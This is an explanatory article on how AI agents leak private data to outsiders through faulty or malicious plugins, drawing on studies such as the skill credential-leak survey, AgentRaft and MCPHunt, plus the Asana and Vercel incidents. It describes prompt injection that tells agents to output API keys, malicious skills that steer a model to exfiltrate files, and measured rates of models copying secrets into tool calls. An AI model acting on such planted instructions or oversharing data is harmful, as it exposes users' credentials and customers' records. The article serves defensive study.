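# Data leaks from AI agents to outside servers through faulty or malicious plugins

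## How agents, middleware and plugins handle private data

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling a software tool and reading the result before it continues. The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called agent middleware (or sometimes a harness, framework or gateway), builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores the state of the conversation and loads plugins. A plugin is any add-on component that a user or administrator loads into the middleware, from a connector for a mail account to a folder of written instructions. Plugins connect an agent to the files and accounts that a person's work depends on. They also bring private data within reach of code by many different authors, and some of that code sends data to servers the user does not control.

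In March 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT call outside web services through plugins. Iqbal and colleagues analysed these plugins in a framework that year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. The latest version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and the US National Security Agency has issued guidance on the protocol. Skills, which are folders of instructions for a model, began at Anthropic in October 2025 and became an open standard that December. According to *Skills, on Their Own* (2026), the same skill file now runs unmodified in coding agents from OpenAI, Google and GitHub. Marketplaces where anyone can publish plugins grew up around these tools in 2025 and 2026.

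### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a heating company's agent to summarise Dana Whitlock's customer file and email the summary to the contractor fitting her boiler. The agent runs on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that people host on their own machines and talk to through channels such as WhatsApp or Slack. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's gateway as the central coordination point, which receives the message, routes it into a session and returns the output.

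Before each step, the middleware assembles the context, which is the text the model receives. According to OpenClaw's *Context*, this contains a system prompt (standing rules, lists of tools and skills, the time, and details of the host machine), the earlier conversation, the calls and results of tools already run, and any attachments. By default, OpenClaw also includes a fixed set of workspace files, such as USER.md and TOOLS.md. In its sample readout, these files account for 23,901 of the system prompt's 38,412 characters. The model therefore receives any private note left in USER.md with every request, even those that don't need it, such as the one about the boiler.

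The middleware then sends the assembled context in a standard network call to the company that runs the model. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the reply is either text for the user or a request to use a tool.

Here the model requests a tool that reads files and supplies the path of Whitlock's record. It does not open the file itself. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) specifies the exchange. The middleware has already asked the tool's program for a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and permitted arguments. The model selects one, and the middleware sends the tool's name and the arguments to the program, which runs the tool and returns a result. The middleware then passes the result to the model. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, add that some middleware first asks the user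 to accept the tool call, and that the result goes back in a further call to the model, so that it can interpret the result.

That further call puts the whole record in the model's context, including Whitlock's address, her account number and the notes on a payment dispute, because a file tool returns the entire file rather than the few lines a contractor needs. The model writes its summary and requests an email tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body as arguments. The email tool sends the message and reports success, and a final model call produces a sentence telling the user so. In total, there are two tool calls and three model calls. The record goes to the provider twice, since each model call includes the earlier results.

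The model writes the body of that email from its context. The protocol does not specify what the body contains, so anything in the context can end up in it.

OpenClaw also keeps session transcripts on disk. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, these can include file contents, command output and secrets that users pasted in. Any process or user with access to the file system can read them. The gateway's own logs may hold summaries of tool calls, errors and web addresses. OpenClaw always redacts logs and transcripts, and administrators can add patterns for things like access tokens and internal hostnames. But patterns only catch text with a recognisable format, so they would miss a remark that someone is behind on her payments. When the context fills up, OpenClaw drops old tool results from the prompt in memory but leaves the transcript on disk unchanged.

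If the email tool runs on someone else's machine, its operator may keep logs too. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers of ChatGPT plugins to redact personal information before writing logs and to avoid storing raw prompt text unless they need it. Users cannot check whether developers do this.

### Four kinds of plugin

Both tools in the example were tool servers, which are separate programs that offer the agent functions to call, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server can run on the user's machine or as a remote service. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the middleware keeps one connection per server and holds the full conversation itself. Its design principles state that servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation" or see into other servers. So the file server got a path and the email server got a message, but neither received the user's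 original request. However, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input from the user or a new completion from the model.

Skills work differently because a skill is a folder of written instructions for the model, often with scripts that the agent can run. Anthropic describes loading in stages: the name and description enter the context at startup and take up about 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the full instructions enter only when a request matches the description. When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, not the code. If a script prints only "Validation passed", the model sees just those two words, whatever else the script did.

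A skill's network access depends on where the agent runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. It has none through Anthropic's API, and in the Claude app its access depends on user and administrator settings. A reviewer who checks a skill's script on one of these products therefore learns little about the others.

A hook is a command that the middleware runs automatically when a specified event occurs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty such events for Claude Code, including the start of a session, the submission of a prompt and the moment before a tool call. The middleware gives the hook a description of the event. Before a tool call, this includes the call's arguments, which in the example are the recipient and text of the email. A hook can be a shell command or a web address. If it is a web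 address, Claude Code posts the event data there, so this kind of hook sends data over the network even in normal use. Many security controls depend on hooks, and one example in the reference blocks commands that would delete files. But hooks run with the user's permissions, as Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* notes, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, point out that they run outside the model's decision path, at times the model may never observe.

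The last kind, the in-process extension, is code that the middleware loads into its own running process. OpenClaw calls these native plugins. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, they run in the same process as the gateway, without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what code can touch), and inside the same trust boundary as OpenClaw's core code. The document describes a malicious one as "equivalent to arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process". GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security advisory database entry dated 3 March, records the same position for plugins that run system commands. OpenClaw's maintainers regard such a plugin as using access it is allowed to have, not as evidence of a vulnerability in OpenClaw. One type of native plugin takes over assembling the context, so the complete input to the model passes through its code by design. Claude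 Code's in-process extensions, called mods, consist of JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls in its own process.

| Kind | Where it runs | What it can read | What the model sees of it | How it can reach the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server, local | A separate process on the user's machine | Through the protocol, the arguments of its own calls; as a process, whatever the user's account can open | The call and the result, but not the work in between | Directly, like any other program, unless a sandbox stops it |
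| Tool server, remote | The operator's machine | The arguments of its calls, and any accounts the user has linked | The call and the result | Freely, within the limits of the operator's hosting |
| Skill | Instructions in the context; scripts wherever the agent runs commands | Instructions can draw on the whole context; scripts can read the files in their environment | Instructions and script output, but not the code of a script it merely runs | Through the agent's other tools, or from a script where the product allows it |
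| Hook | A process that the middleware starts, or a web address that it calls | The event data; a command can also open whatever the user can | Often nothing | Directly from a command, or as a web request that carries the event data |
| In-process extension | Inside the middleware | Whatever the middleware holds, including conversations and credentials | Nothing, unless it offers a tool or adds text to the context | Directly, from the middleware's own process |

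A single package can combine several of these components. A Claude Code plugin can bundle hooks, and a skill's file can define hooks that stay active for the rest of the session once the agent has used the skill. A native OpenClaw plugin can register tools, hooks and network services. A package's marketplace label is therefore a poor guide to what it can access, and a security team does better to classify each component than the package as a whole.

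### Ambient authority

When a program opens a file on an ordinary computer, the operating system checks which account the program runs under, but not what the file will be used for. An installed component therefore inherits the rights of the program that runs it, whether or not it needs them. Security engineers call this ambient authority, and it explains most of the table's third column. The alternative is to give a component access only to what it needs, such as one folder and one network address.

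The email server in the example needs a message and a connection to a mail host. If it runs locally under the user's account with no sandbox, it can also open the user's saved passwords for other services, family photographs and tax returns. It can read the conversation too, because the transcript is stored on the same disk and MCP's rule withholding conversations from servers limits only what the middleware delivers to them.

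OpenClaw advises users to assume that anything in its state directory may contain secrets or private data. It lists session transcripts, WhatsApp credentials, access tokens for the gateway and login tokens for MCP servers. A native plugin has access to all of this without further permission, because the gateway must read these files to work.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires middleware that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command it will run and get the user's approval. It only recommends that the middleware warn users that servers run with the same privileges as the program that starts them, and that it run servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges. A product can therefore comply by showing an approval dialog while still giving the server all the privileges of the program that starts it.

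An agent uses an access token to reach a mailbox or other online account, and the token's scope determines what its holder can do. The guidance describes servers that advertise every scope they support and middleware that requests them all at the start. A plugin that only needs to send email may then hold a token that also lets it read years of past messages.

### Who counts as a third party

Some transfers are not leaks, such as an email that the contractor is supposed to receive and the company's mail host has to carry. A third party is any person or organisation that can see data the agent sends, except those that handle data solely on the user's behalf. The contractor is a third party, and so is a plugin's author who receives usage statistics from every installation. The mail host is not a third party if its contract limits it to delivering and storing mail.

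A user may want an agent to send data to a third party. Over-exposure means sending a third party data that the user did not mean to share and the task did not need. For example, the email should include Whitlock's address and the model of her boiler, but not her payment dispute.

The model's provider receives more data than anyone else, because it gets the full context at every step. Whether it counts as a third party under the definition depends on what it may do with the text. If it computes the reply and its terms forbid any other use, it handles the data on the user's behalf and is not a third party. If it may train future models on the text or study it to improve its products, it is a third party. Terms can differ between two accounts with the same company, so a team has to read the terms of the account it actually uses. Storing text for a while to detect abuse is harder to classify,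 because the provider then has a purpose of its own, though a narrow one. A cautious team would count such a provider as a third party for its most sensitive data. If the model runs on the user's own hardware, there is no outside provider to classify.

Plugins can also change who the provider is. In OpenClaw, the connection to a model company is a plugin, so whoever installs and selects one decides where the contexts go. A tool server may also pass the arguments it receives to another company's model, under terms the user has never read.

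To trace data through a set of plugins, it helps to identify sources and sinks. A source is a function that brings in private data, like the tool that read Whitlock's record. A sink is a function that makes data visible to a third party, like the tool that sent the email. Some functions are both. For example, a web search brings in outside text, which may be private, and shows the search terms to the company that runs the search engine.

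### Two routes out, and the author's intent

Whitlock's account number could reach an outsider by two routes. On the direct route, the plugin's own code sends the data without involving the model. For example, the file server might read her record and return it as usual, but also send a copy to the server's author. On the model-carried route, the model copies data from its context into a call to a sink, for example by putting the account number into the email. In that case, the file and email servers have done nothing except read a file and send a message.

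When the model leaks private data through a tool call, the data appears in the call's arguments, where a person can read it in the transcript or, with the right settings, before the call goes out. When the file server sends the data out directly, the transcript is identical to that of a clean run, so a team can find the leak only by watching the network or the process, or by reading the code.

Some defences work against leaks that pass through the model, and others against servers that send data out themselves. Model Context Protocol recommends that middleware show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system). Model Context Protocol (2024) gave the same advice. It is sensible when the model carries the data, but it does nothing against a server that sends out files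 by itself, because the inputs on the screen are ordinary. A sandbox with no network access stops the file server from transmitting a copy, but the record still goes back into the context, and the model can still pass it to the email server, which needs a connection to work.

Isolating servers from each other does not stop the model from carrying data between them either. The middleware keeps the file server and the email server apart, but it puts both servers' results into one context, which the model uses to write each new call. Model Context Protocol (2026) concludes in a blog post that, since users routinely combine tools from several servers, the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". A team that approves plugins one at a time can therefore fail to review the combination of one plugin that reads private data and another that can send it out.

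Some cases need care to classify because they can involve both routes. A skill folder can contain a script that uploads a file, which is the direct route, and instructions that tell the model to paste the file into a web form, which is the model-carried route. If a remote server receives too much data from the model and its operator then sells it, the data has leaked first by the model-carried route and then by the direct one. A remedy has to deal with the first transfer, since the user has no control over the second.

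Either route can involve a faulty plugin, whose author made a mistake, or a malicious one, whose author wrote it to steal data. A careless author may give an email tool an extra argument for "all relevant background", which the model then fills in. A malicious author may publish a plugin that contains no network code, only text that instructs the model to pass data to another plugin. Data can also leak when no plugin is at fault. This happens with the boiler email if the model includes the payment dispute, since both tools worked as described and the harm came from combining them.

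A leak exposes a customer's account number whether the plugin is faulty or malicious, but intent affects how hard the leak is to find. A faulty plugin usually behaves the same in a test as in daily use, so a tester has a fair chance of catching the leak by planting a canary, a unique dummy secret whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak, provided the test reaches the faulty code. A malicious plugin's developer can make it behave well for as long as anyone is likely to be testing, so a clean result is weaker evidence against deliberate leaks than against accidental ones.

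## Bugs in a plugin's own code

The most common mistake in published skills is a leftover print statement. A developer writing a script that logs in to an online service adds a line that prints the access token, so she can check that the login works. The token appears in her own terminal, where nobody else reads it. She then publishes the skill without deleting the line.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports this bug in a skill that connects agents to Google Workspace, Google's office suite. The script printed an access token, which opens the account for a limited time, often about an hour, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. A leaked copy of the refresh token can therefore remain useful for much longer.

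### From a print statement to a third party

Suppose the heating company's agent uses a skill with this bug to find a free afternoon in the office calendar for Dana Whitlock's boiler. The token then travels as follows:

1. The model asks the middleware to run the skill's script.
2. The script logs in to the calendar and prints the token, followed by the free afternoons. Both go to standard output, the stream to which a command-line program writes its results.
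3. The middleware captures standard output, because that is how it learns what the script found, and puts all of it into the context.
4. The next model call sends the context, token included, to the model's provider, and later calls send it again.
5. The middleware saves the result in the session transcript, and sometimes in a log as well.

By step 3 the token is somewhere it should not be, but it may still be on the company's own machine. The provider receives it at step 4, but counts as a third party only if its terms let it use the text for its own purposes. An outside log service receives the token if the company forwards transcripts or logs there, and the same test applies to that service's contract. The model may also copy the token into a later call to a sink, such as the email to the contractor. If the heating company runs the model on its own hardware and keeps its logs in-house,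 this bug exposes the token to outsiders only if a later tool call sends it out.

Models copy secrets into tool calls even when no attacker asks them to. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted canaries in files and databases and gave five models tasks that involved several tool servers. Some tasks, such as writing a summary or a script, could be completed without the secret. On those tasks, the models handled credentials unsafely in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. Many of the destinations were local files and databases, so these are not rates of disclosure to outsiders, but they show that a secret in the context often ends up in a later call.

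Chen and colleagues point out that a person can also ask the agent to show the tokens in its output. This discloses something only if the person asking does not own the account, for instance in a Slack channel where several people share one agent.

Chen and colleagues recommend that middleware remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before the output enters the context. A filter at step 3 protects the provider call, the transcript and every later tool call, whereas a filter on stored transcripts acts too late to protect the provider call or the later tool calls. In either position, the filter has the same weakness as OpenClaw's log redaction, and would miss a leftover line that printed Whitlock's customer record.

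### How often published skills leak credentials

To measure how common such mistakes are, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace for open-source skills, on 12 February 2026. From the 170,226 active and historical skills in the snapshot, they drew a random 10% sample of 17,022 skills, which contained 37,409 source code files.

The researchers first filtered the sample without running any of the skills. A keyword search covered nine kinds of credential, from cloud keys to the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, and 8,343 skills had no match in their code or instructions. For instructions, the researchers kept a match only if the surrounding sentences described handling the secret or used wording typical of attempts to manipulate a model or a person. For code, a parser checked whether the program passed the matched item to a function that sends data over the network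 or writes to a log or file. These filters left 3,156 skills.

The researchers ran each of these skills in an isolated container with Claude Code and dummy credentials. Each credential was a canary, with a marker unique to the skill. They recorded network traffic, file writes and printed output. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary request based on its advertised purpose, and three times on material containing an adversarial instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key (a password that one program uses to identify itself to another). A skill advanced to the last stage if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one adversarial run, and 1,427 did.

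Three of the researchers then compared what each skill had done with what its documentation promised. They labelled 907 skills benign because these only sent a key to a particular service, as they were meant to. They judged 437 skills negligent and 83 malicious, a total of 520, or 3.1% of the sample. Intent is a matter of judgement, but the three reviewers mostly agreed before discussing their differences (the mean Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

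The 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues, which Chen and colleagues sorted into ten patterns:

| Label | Pattern | What it covers | Issues | Share of issues under that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Information exposure | Console logs, debugging output, responses from online services | 1,007 | 73.5% |
| Negligent | Hard-coded credentials | Secrets in source code, documentation or settings files | 249 | 18.2% |
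| Negligent | Insecure storage | Secrets in command-line arguments, process parameters or web addresses | 110 | 8.0% |
| Negligent | Artifact leakage | Secrets in command histories, temporary files or caches | 5 | 0.4% |
| Malicious | Remote exploitation | Backdoors through which an outsider can run commands | 176 | 52.2% |
| Malicious | Defence evasion | Code in a disguised or encoded form | 116 | 34.4% |
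| Malicious | Credential compromise | Theft of keys and settings, or tricks to obtain them | 28 | 8.3% |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | Keyloggers, hostile web scripts, uploads to an attacker's address | 12 | 3.6% |
| Malicious | Resource hijacking | Cryptocurrency mining | 4 | 1.2% |
| Malicious | Persistence | Lasting access for the attacker | 1 | 0.3% |

The study's best-known figure is that debug logging accounts for 73.5% of vulnerabilities, but this is a share of the 1,371 issues in negligent skills. The share of all 1,708 issues is 59%. That larger total isn't very informative, because it combines leftover print statements with things like disguised code and mining software, which are not leaks in themselves. One skill can also contain many print statements, so it is more useful to count skills than issues. Of the 437 negligent skills, 352 had at least one debug logging issue, and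 those 352 make up about 2% of the sample.

### What the rates mean for a user

Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked once it reaches any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs. A token in the agent's context counts, even if it goes no further. Of the 520 skills that leaked credentials, 394 exposed them in printed output, 97 exposed them in files, and 68 sent them to a server or web address that an attacker controlled. Some skills did more than one of these. The 68 are the clear cases of disclosure to a third party, and make up 0.4% of all the skills sampled. For most of the others, the evidence shows the credential getting only as far as step 3 of the calendar example.

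The researchers also describe 466 of the affected skills as leaking during normal execution, but their run counts support a smaller number. They labelled 237 skills negligent because of the adversarial runs, after seeing a leak in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The other 283 affected skills leaked in at least two ordinary runs, and 200 of those were negligent. A reasonable starting estimate for how many published skills leak by mistake in everyday use is therefore 200 in 17,022, or about 1.2%.

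It is also unclear how far the 237 skills are to blame. The dummy keys were in places such as environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) and configuration files, which an agent can often read without a skill's help. Chen and colleagues report no comparison runs with the skill removed. Some of these leaks may come from the agent's tendency to follow hostile text, in which case a perfectly written skill would not have prevented them.

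Other features of the method push the count down. The parser worked only on Python and JavaScript, looked at one function at a time, and missed secrets first copied into another variable. Each run had a limit of two minutes. Real services would also reject a dummy key, so the sandbox may seldom have reached code that runs only after a successful login. The true share of faulty skills on the marketplace could be higher than 3.1% even if some of the 237 aren't faulty.

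All of these rates are per published skill, so a skill that nobody uses counts as much as one that thousands of people have installed. A company with twenty skills cannot multiply twenty by 3.1% to estimate how many of its own are affected, because people do not choose skills at random. Popular skills may have had more scrutiny, or they may be larger and have more places for a bug. Chen and colleagues call the problem most acute among web scrapers, which collect data from websites and make up 17.1% of the affected skills. Without the number of scrapers in the whole sample, however, that share does not show whether scrapers leak more often than other skills.

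According to Chen and colleagues, 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) can be found only by considering a skill's instructions and code together. However, only 309 candidates passed their filter's check on instructions, so the code check alone must have flagged at least 88 of the 397. Some cases could therefore be found without the instructions, though reviewers may have needed them to decide whether a transfer was legitimate.

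### Hard-coded secrets and insecure storage

A hard-coded secret is a password or key that a developer has typed into the source code. The secret usually belongs to the developer rather than the user, and anyone who downloads the skill can read it. Chen and colleagues found 249 cases in 107 skills. API keys were the most common type, at 29.7%, followed by other tokens at 24.5%.

An exposed key can harm users even when it belongs to someone else. One web-scraping skill attached a built-in login cookie to every request it sent. People who installed it browsed under another person's login without choosing to, and the account's owner might be able to see what they did there. A skill might also store documents in its developer's cloud account and contain that account's key in its code. If the heating company's agent used such a skill to file Whitlock's record, anyone who had read the code could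 fetch the record.

In about 72% of the 107 skills, the developers' notes on their changes showed signs of AI-assisted programming, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that coding assistants may be spreading insecure habits. But they don't give the share for skills without hard-coded secrets, so the 72% could just reflect how many skill developers use these assistants. After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases, though some secrets remain in copies of the repositories.

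Insecure storage, which affected 77 skills, means that a skill puts the user's credential where other software can read it. Typically the script starts another program with the password as a command-line argument. Other programs on the same computer can often list those arguments, and middleware that logs commands will log the password too. Artifact leakage involves files that a skill leaves behind. A skill for packaging Mac software wrote an unencrypted private signing key to the shared temporary directory, which every account on most Unix systems can read. Someone who copied the key could sign software in the developer's name.

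Neither fault sends anything over the network. Another program has to read the secret first, and the user's other plugins often can because of ambient authority.

### Faults on the server side

A remote tool server can disclose data even if every component on the user's machine works correctly. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that agents could work with its customers' projects and tasks. On 4 June it discovered a bug and took the server offline. In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server and that the incident did not result from a hack.

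A service like Asana's holds the data of many organisations in one system. For each request, it has to check both that the user may see this type of object and that the object belongs to the user's organisation. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, attributes the flaw to incomplete access control, which let users see other customers' data if it was of a type they were allowed to see. An employee who asked an agent for overdue tasks might then have received another company's tasks, and the model would have summarised them like any others.

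Asana notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after it found the bug. Its public status page was less informative. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) keeps a copy of the entry, which opens on 5 June under the title "MCP Maintenance", with a message that the server was unavailable to customers who had opted in. The server returned on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so each customer had to decide whether to reconnect.

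Asana told BleepingComputer that the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The company has more than 130,000 paying customers. UpGuard reports no sign that attackers used the bug or that anyone viewed another customer's information, so the 1,000 are best understood as organisations whose data others might have seen. Li and colleagues write in *MCPHunt* that the flaw exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations, which goes further than Asana's account.

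An affected customer could not have prevented the leak with a sandbox or an approval dialog, because any disclosure took place in another company's session. It also could not have read the server's code before connecting. It might have found the bug by setting up test accounts in two separate organisations, planting a canary in one and searching for it from the other. Otherwise, its main choice was whether to connect. Asana's documentation page *MCP Server* describes the server as an experimental beta tool in which users may encounter "bugs, errors, or unexpected results".

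Asana asked customers to review what they had retrieved through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. If an agent retrieved the tasks, copies may also remain in session transcripts, logs and the records of whichever company runs the model, which Asana does not control.

### Telemetry and crash reports

Some plugins are designed to automatically send their developers information about how people use them, called telemetry. Developers use it to find out which features matter and what goes wrong. Telemetry becomes over-exposure when it includes more data than users realise and more than their tasks need.

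In 2026 a developer was using Claude Code on a project unrelated to Vercel, a web hosting company, when Vercel's plugin displayed an unexpected request to share prompts with the company. The developer then read the plugin's source code, and TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'* reports the findings. At the start of each session, the plugin sent a device identifier, operating system details, the programming frameworks it had detected and the versions of installed tools. It also sent the full text of the bash commands run in Claude Code, which are typed instructions an agent uses to operate a computer. It sent all of this by default, but sent the text of prompts only with the user's consent.

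The plugin collected this data through hooks. One ran on every prompt a user submitted, and others ran on general events such as tool calls, so the plugin collected data from all of a user's projects. It could already recognise a Vercel project, but it collected telemetry whether or not it found one. A member of the plugin's team, andrewqu, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that they did not want to limit the plugin to detected Vercel projects because they also wanted to help people start new ones. That is a reason for the plugin to be active in an empty folder, but a weaker reason to collect commands from an established project unrelated to Vercel.

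The consent question described the data already being collected as "anonymous usage data". But a command is free text, and removing the user's name from the report leaves the command's contents intact. If the heating company's agent searches a folder for Dana Whitlock's file, her name is in the command. A skill with insecure storage may instruct the agent to put a password in a command. If the user also runs a plugin that reports every command, the password goes to that plugin's developer, who never wanted it.

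Users also had little chance of noticing, because the plugin added instructions to the context telling the model to ask about sharing prompts and then run a command based on the answer. The question therefore looked like it came from Claude Code. To turn off the remaining telemetry, users had to set an environment variable or edit a configuration file. The instructions for this were in the plugin's directory but did not appear during installation. Vercel had not answered TechRadar's request for comment when the article appeared. The company's separate command-line tool also collects usage data unless users opt out, according to Vercel's *Telemetry*.

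An opt-out covers only what the vendor classes as telemetry. Chaser Systems' *what data do coding agents send and where to* reports on the recorded network traffic of several coding agents, including Junie, which runs inside JetBrains' programming editors. With telemetry switched off, Junie still sent all prompts through a JetBrains server. The tester had chosen an Anthropic model, but Junie first called an OpenAI model to summarise the steps of the task. The telemetry switch does not affect some of this traffic because the product needs it to work. A team that wants to know who receives its prompts therefore has to check the network connections as well as the settings.

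The contents of crash reports are harder to predict. When a program fails, an error-reporting library can collect the error message, the chain of functions that led to the failure and, depending on its settings, the values those functions were handling. It sends these to a service where the developer can study them. If the email tool failed because the contractor's address had a typo, the crash report might include the whole message, with Whitlock's address and any mention of her payment dispute. The developer has good reason to want those details because they may explain the failure.

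A test in which every call succeeds will miss this kind of leak. To trigger the failure, a tester can give the email tool an invalid address and a message containing a canary, then watch where the plugin connects. Encryption may hide the canary, but a connection to a host unrelated to sending mail is a reason to read the error-handling code.

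## Working plugins that together send too much

An agent can leak data even when no plugin has a bug and no attacker is involved. This happens when the model includes Dana Whitlock's payment dispute in the email to her contractor. Someone reviewing the code of the file and email servers will find nothing to fix.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such leaks to two common features of agents. First, tools return a lot of data, because developers cannot predict which fields each request will need and a function that fetches an entire record can serve many requests. Second, models often fail to identify which fields to withhold, even when they can recognise a card number as sensitive.

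### A definition of over-exposure

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asked an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of the latest payment in a transaction file. The file tool returned the full entry, including the card number and the CVV, the security code printed on the card. The model put all four items in the email.

They define over-exposed data as:

`D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total`

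Each term is a set of data fields. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, the backslash removes one set from another, and ∩ keeps only what two sets share.

| Term | Meaning | In the auditor example |
|---|---|---|
| D_total | Everything the source returned | Date, amount, card number, CVV |
| D_trans | What the agent sent to the sink | Date, amount, card number, CVV |
| D_int | What the user meant to send | Date, amount |
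| D_nec | What the sink needs to carry out the request | Date, amount |
| D_OE | Over-exposed data | Card number, CVV |

Removing the date and amount from the four items in the email leaves the card number and CVV. These count as over-exposed because they came from the transaction file.

A user may ask an agent to pay a bill without mentioning a card number, but the payment service needs one, so D_nec includes it. The intersection with D_total excludes text that did not come from the source, such as the email's greeting.

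The formula also leaves out private data that reached the model some other way. For example, a private note in OpenClaw's USER.md file could end up in the auditor's email without counting as over-exposed. The formula has no term for sensitivity either, so an unneeded invoice number counts as much as a CVV.

D_int is clear in this example because the user named two fields. If the user had only asked the agent to summarise Whitlock's file for the contractor, reasonable people could disagree about whether the summary should include her phone number.

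### Testing every path from a source to a sink

Lin and colleagues published their testing software, also called AgentRaft, in March 2026 and have since revised the paper. The software works in five steps:

1. It lists the agent's functions and draws an arrow from one function to another wherever the output of one could supply an input to the other. It rules out pairs with incompatible data types, then asks a model about the rest.
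2. It follows the arrows to find every path without loops from a source to a sink, which a security team can also do for its own plugins.
3. For each path, it divides the fields of an invented record into those the user will ask to send and those the user will not mention. A model then writes five natural-sounding requests.
4. The agent carries out each request while the software records what the source returned and what the sink received. A model matches up any fields that the agent has reworded.
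5. Three models vote on each extra field, deciding whether the agent could have fulfilled the request without it. If most of them think so, the field is over-exposed.

A path counts as affected if at least one of its five requests leads to over-exposure. The software chooses the fields in step 3 before the agent runs, so nobody has to guess afterwards what the user wanted.

Tests find many more leaking paths with the graph. In the March version, the researchers also tested an office agent with requests that a model wrote without the graph. After 300 of these requests, they had found about a fifth of the 94 paths known to leak, compared with 69% after 50 requests with the graph. Trying a new set of plugins on a few everyday tasks is therefore a weak test.

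Lin and colleagues first ran the software on four agents they had built, with 233 functions in total. It flagged 319 of 474 paths, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of the flagged paths (92.5%). The researchers do not estimate how many affected paths it missed, since nobody can list every request a user might make.

They then tested five existing agents and found over-exposure on 759 of 2,337 paths, or 32.5%. In those cases, 79.57% of the fields the agents sent were unneeded. The human check covered only the purpose-built agents, but if the same precision held here, about 700 of the 759 findings would be genuine. The March version reported over-exposure on 57.07% of paths in a test environment covering four kinds of work.

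These percentages don't measure rates in everyday use, because every request in the test moved data from a source to a sink, whereas many ordinary requests send nothing to a third party. The tools were imitations of real ones, and all five agents ran on the same model. On the other hand, the test cases were easy, because the requests stated exactly which fields to send.

### How far to trust models as judges

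The count of over-exposed fields depends on the vote in step 5. To check the vote, two researchers labelled a sample of 961 fields by hand. The three models together caught 98.25% of the unneeded fields, and 97.48% of the fields they flagged were unneeded. On the office agent's sample, voting reduced false alarms from 8 with the best single model to 4, and missed unneeded fields from 22 to 3.

Those figures may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the March version describes a sample of 100 requests per agent that all led to over-exposure, while the revised version describes 50 that did and 50 that did not, yet the committee's counts are the same in both. Second, two of the three judges also helped create the test. One built the graph and invented the data, and the other wrote the requests. A vote corrects only the mistakes that models make independently.

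The instructions to the judges are also strict. A field is necessary only if the agent could not fulfill the request without it, so relevance is not enough. If the heating company asked the agent to send Whitlock's address and boiler model to the contractor, and the agent added her phone number, the phone number would count as over-exposed, even though many users would be glad to have it included.

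Models seem to judge leaks well when someone has written down what the agent may share. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 protected items, which the paper credits largely to clear written privacy rules. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead asked four leading models to decide from context whether an agent's message leaked something sensitive. The models agreed only moderately with one another (mean Cohen's kappa of 0.47), but agreement rose to 0.71 when they could see how people had assessed other responses to the same request.

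The people in that study did not agree much better, with a kappa of 0.56. So some of the disagreement is about what privacy requires, and a more accurate judge would not remove it.

AgentRaft's judges have something close to a written rule. The request specifies what the user wants to send, so the judges only have to determine whether the task needs anything more. Their accuracy is believable for the auditor's email, but it probably does not carry over to vague requests, such as asking for a summary of Whitlock's file.

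Model judges can also err mostly by missing sensitive information. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, a model judge matched the majority view of three people in 88% of cases. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, the judge missed sensitive information that the people had spotted, so leak rates based on that judge are probably too low.

### Following planted secrets between servers

In *MCPHunt*, first published in April 2026 and since revised, Li and colleagues gave an agent eight tool servers, including ones for files, a database, a web browser and a command line. They tracked exact strings, called canaries, so they needed no judge for the main results. Most of the canaries were realistic API keys and passwords, and some were in web pages. A run counted as unsafe if the agent read a canary and then wrote it somewhere it did not belong, such as a script or another server's database.

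Of the 147 tasks, 12 were harmless controls and the other 135 covered nine kinds of path, such as from a web page to a local file. The researchers ran the tasks with five models in several versions of the workspace, which produced 3,615 recorded runs.

Some of the tasks require copying secrets. An agent told to "copy everything" in a project to a new folder has to copy the passwords too, while an agent asked to write a handover document for a new colleague can leave them out. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks this way before running any of them. Two outside annotators later sorted them using the same written rules and agreed with each other on 138 of the 147 tasks.

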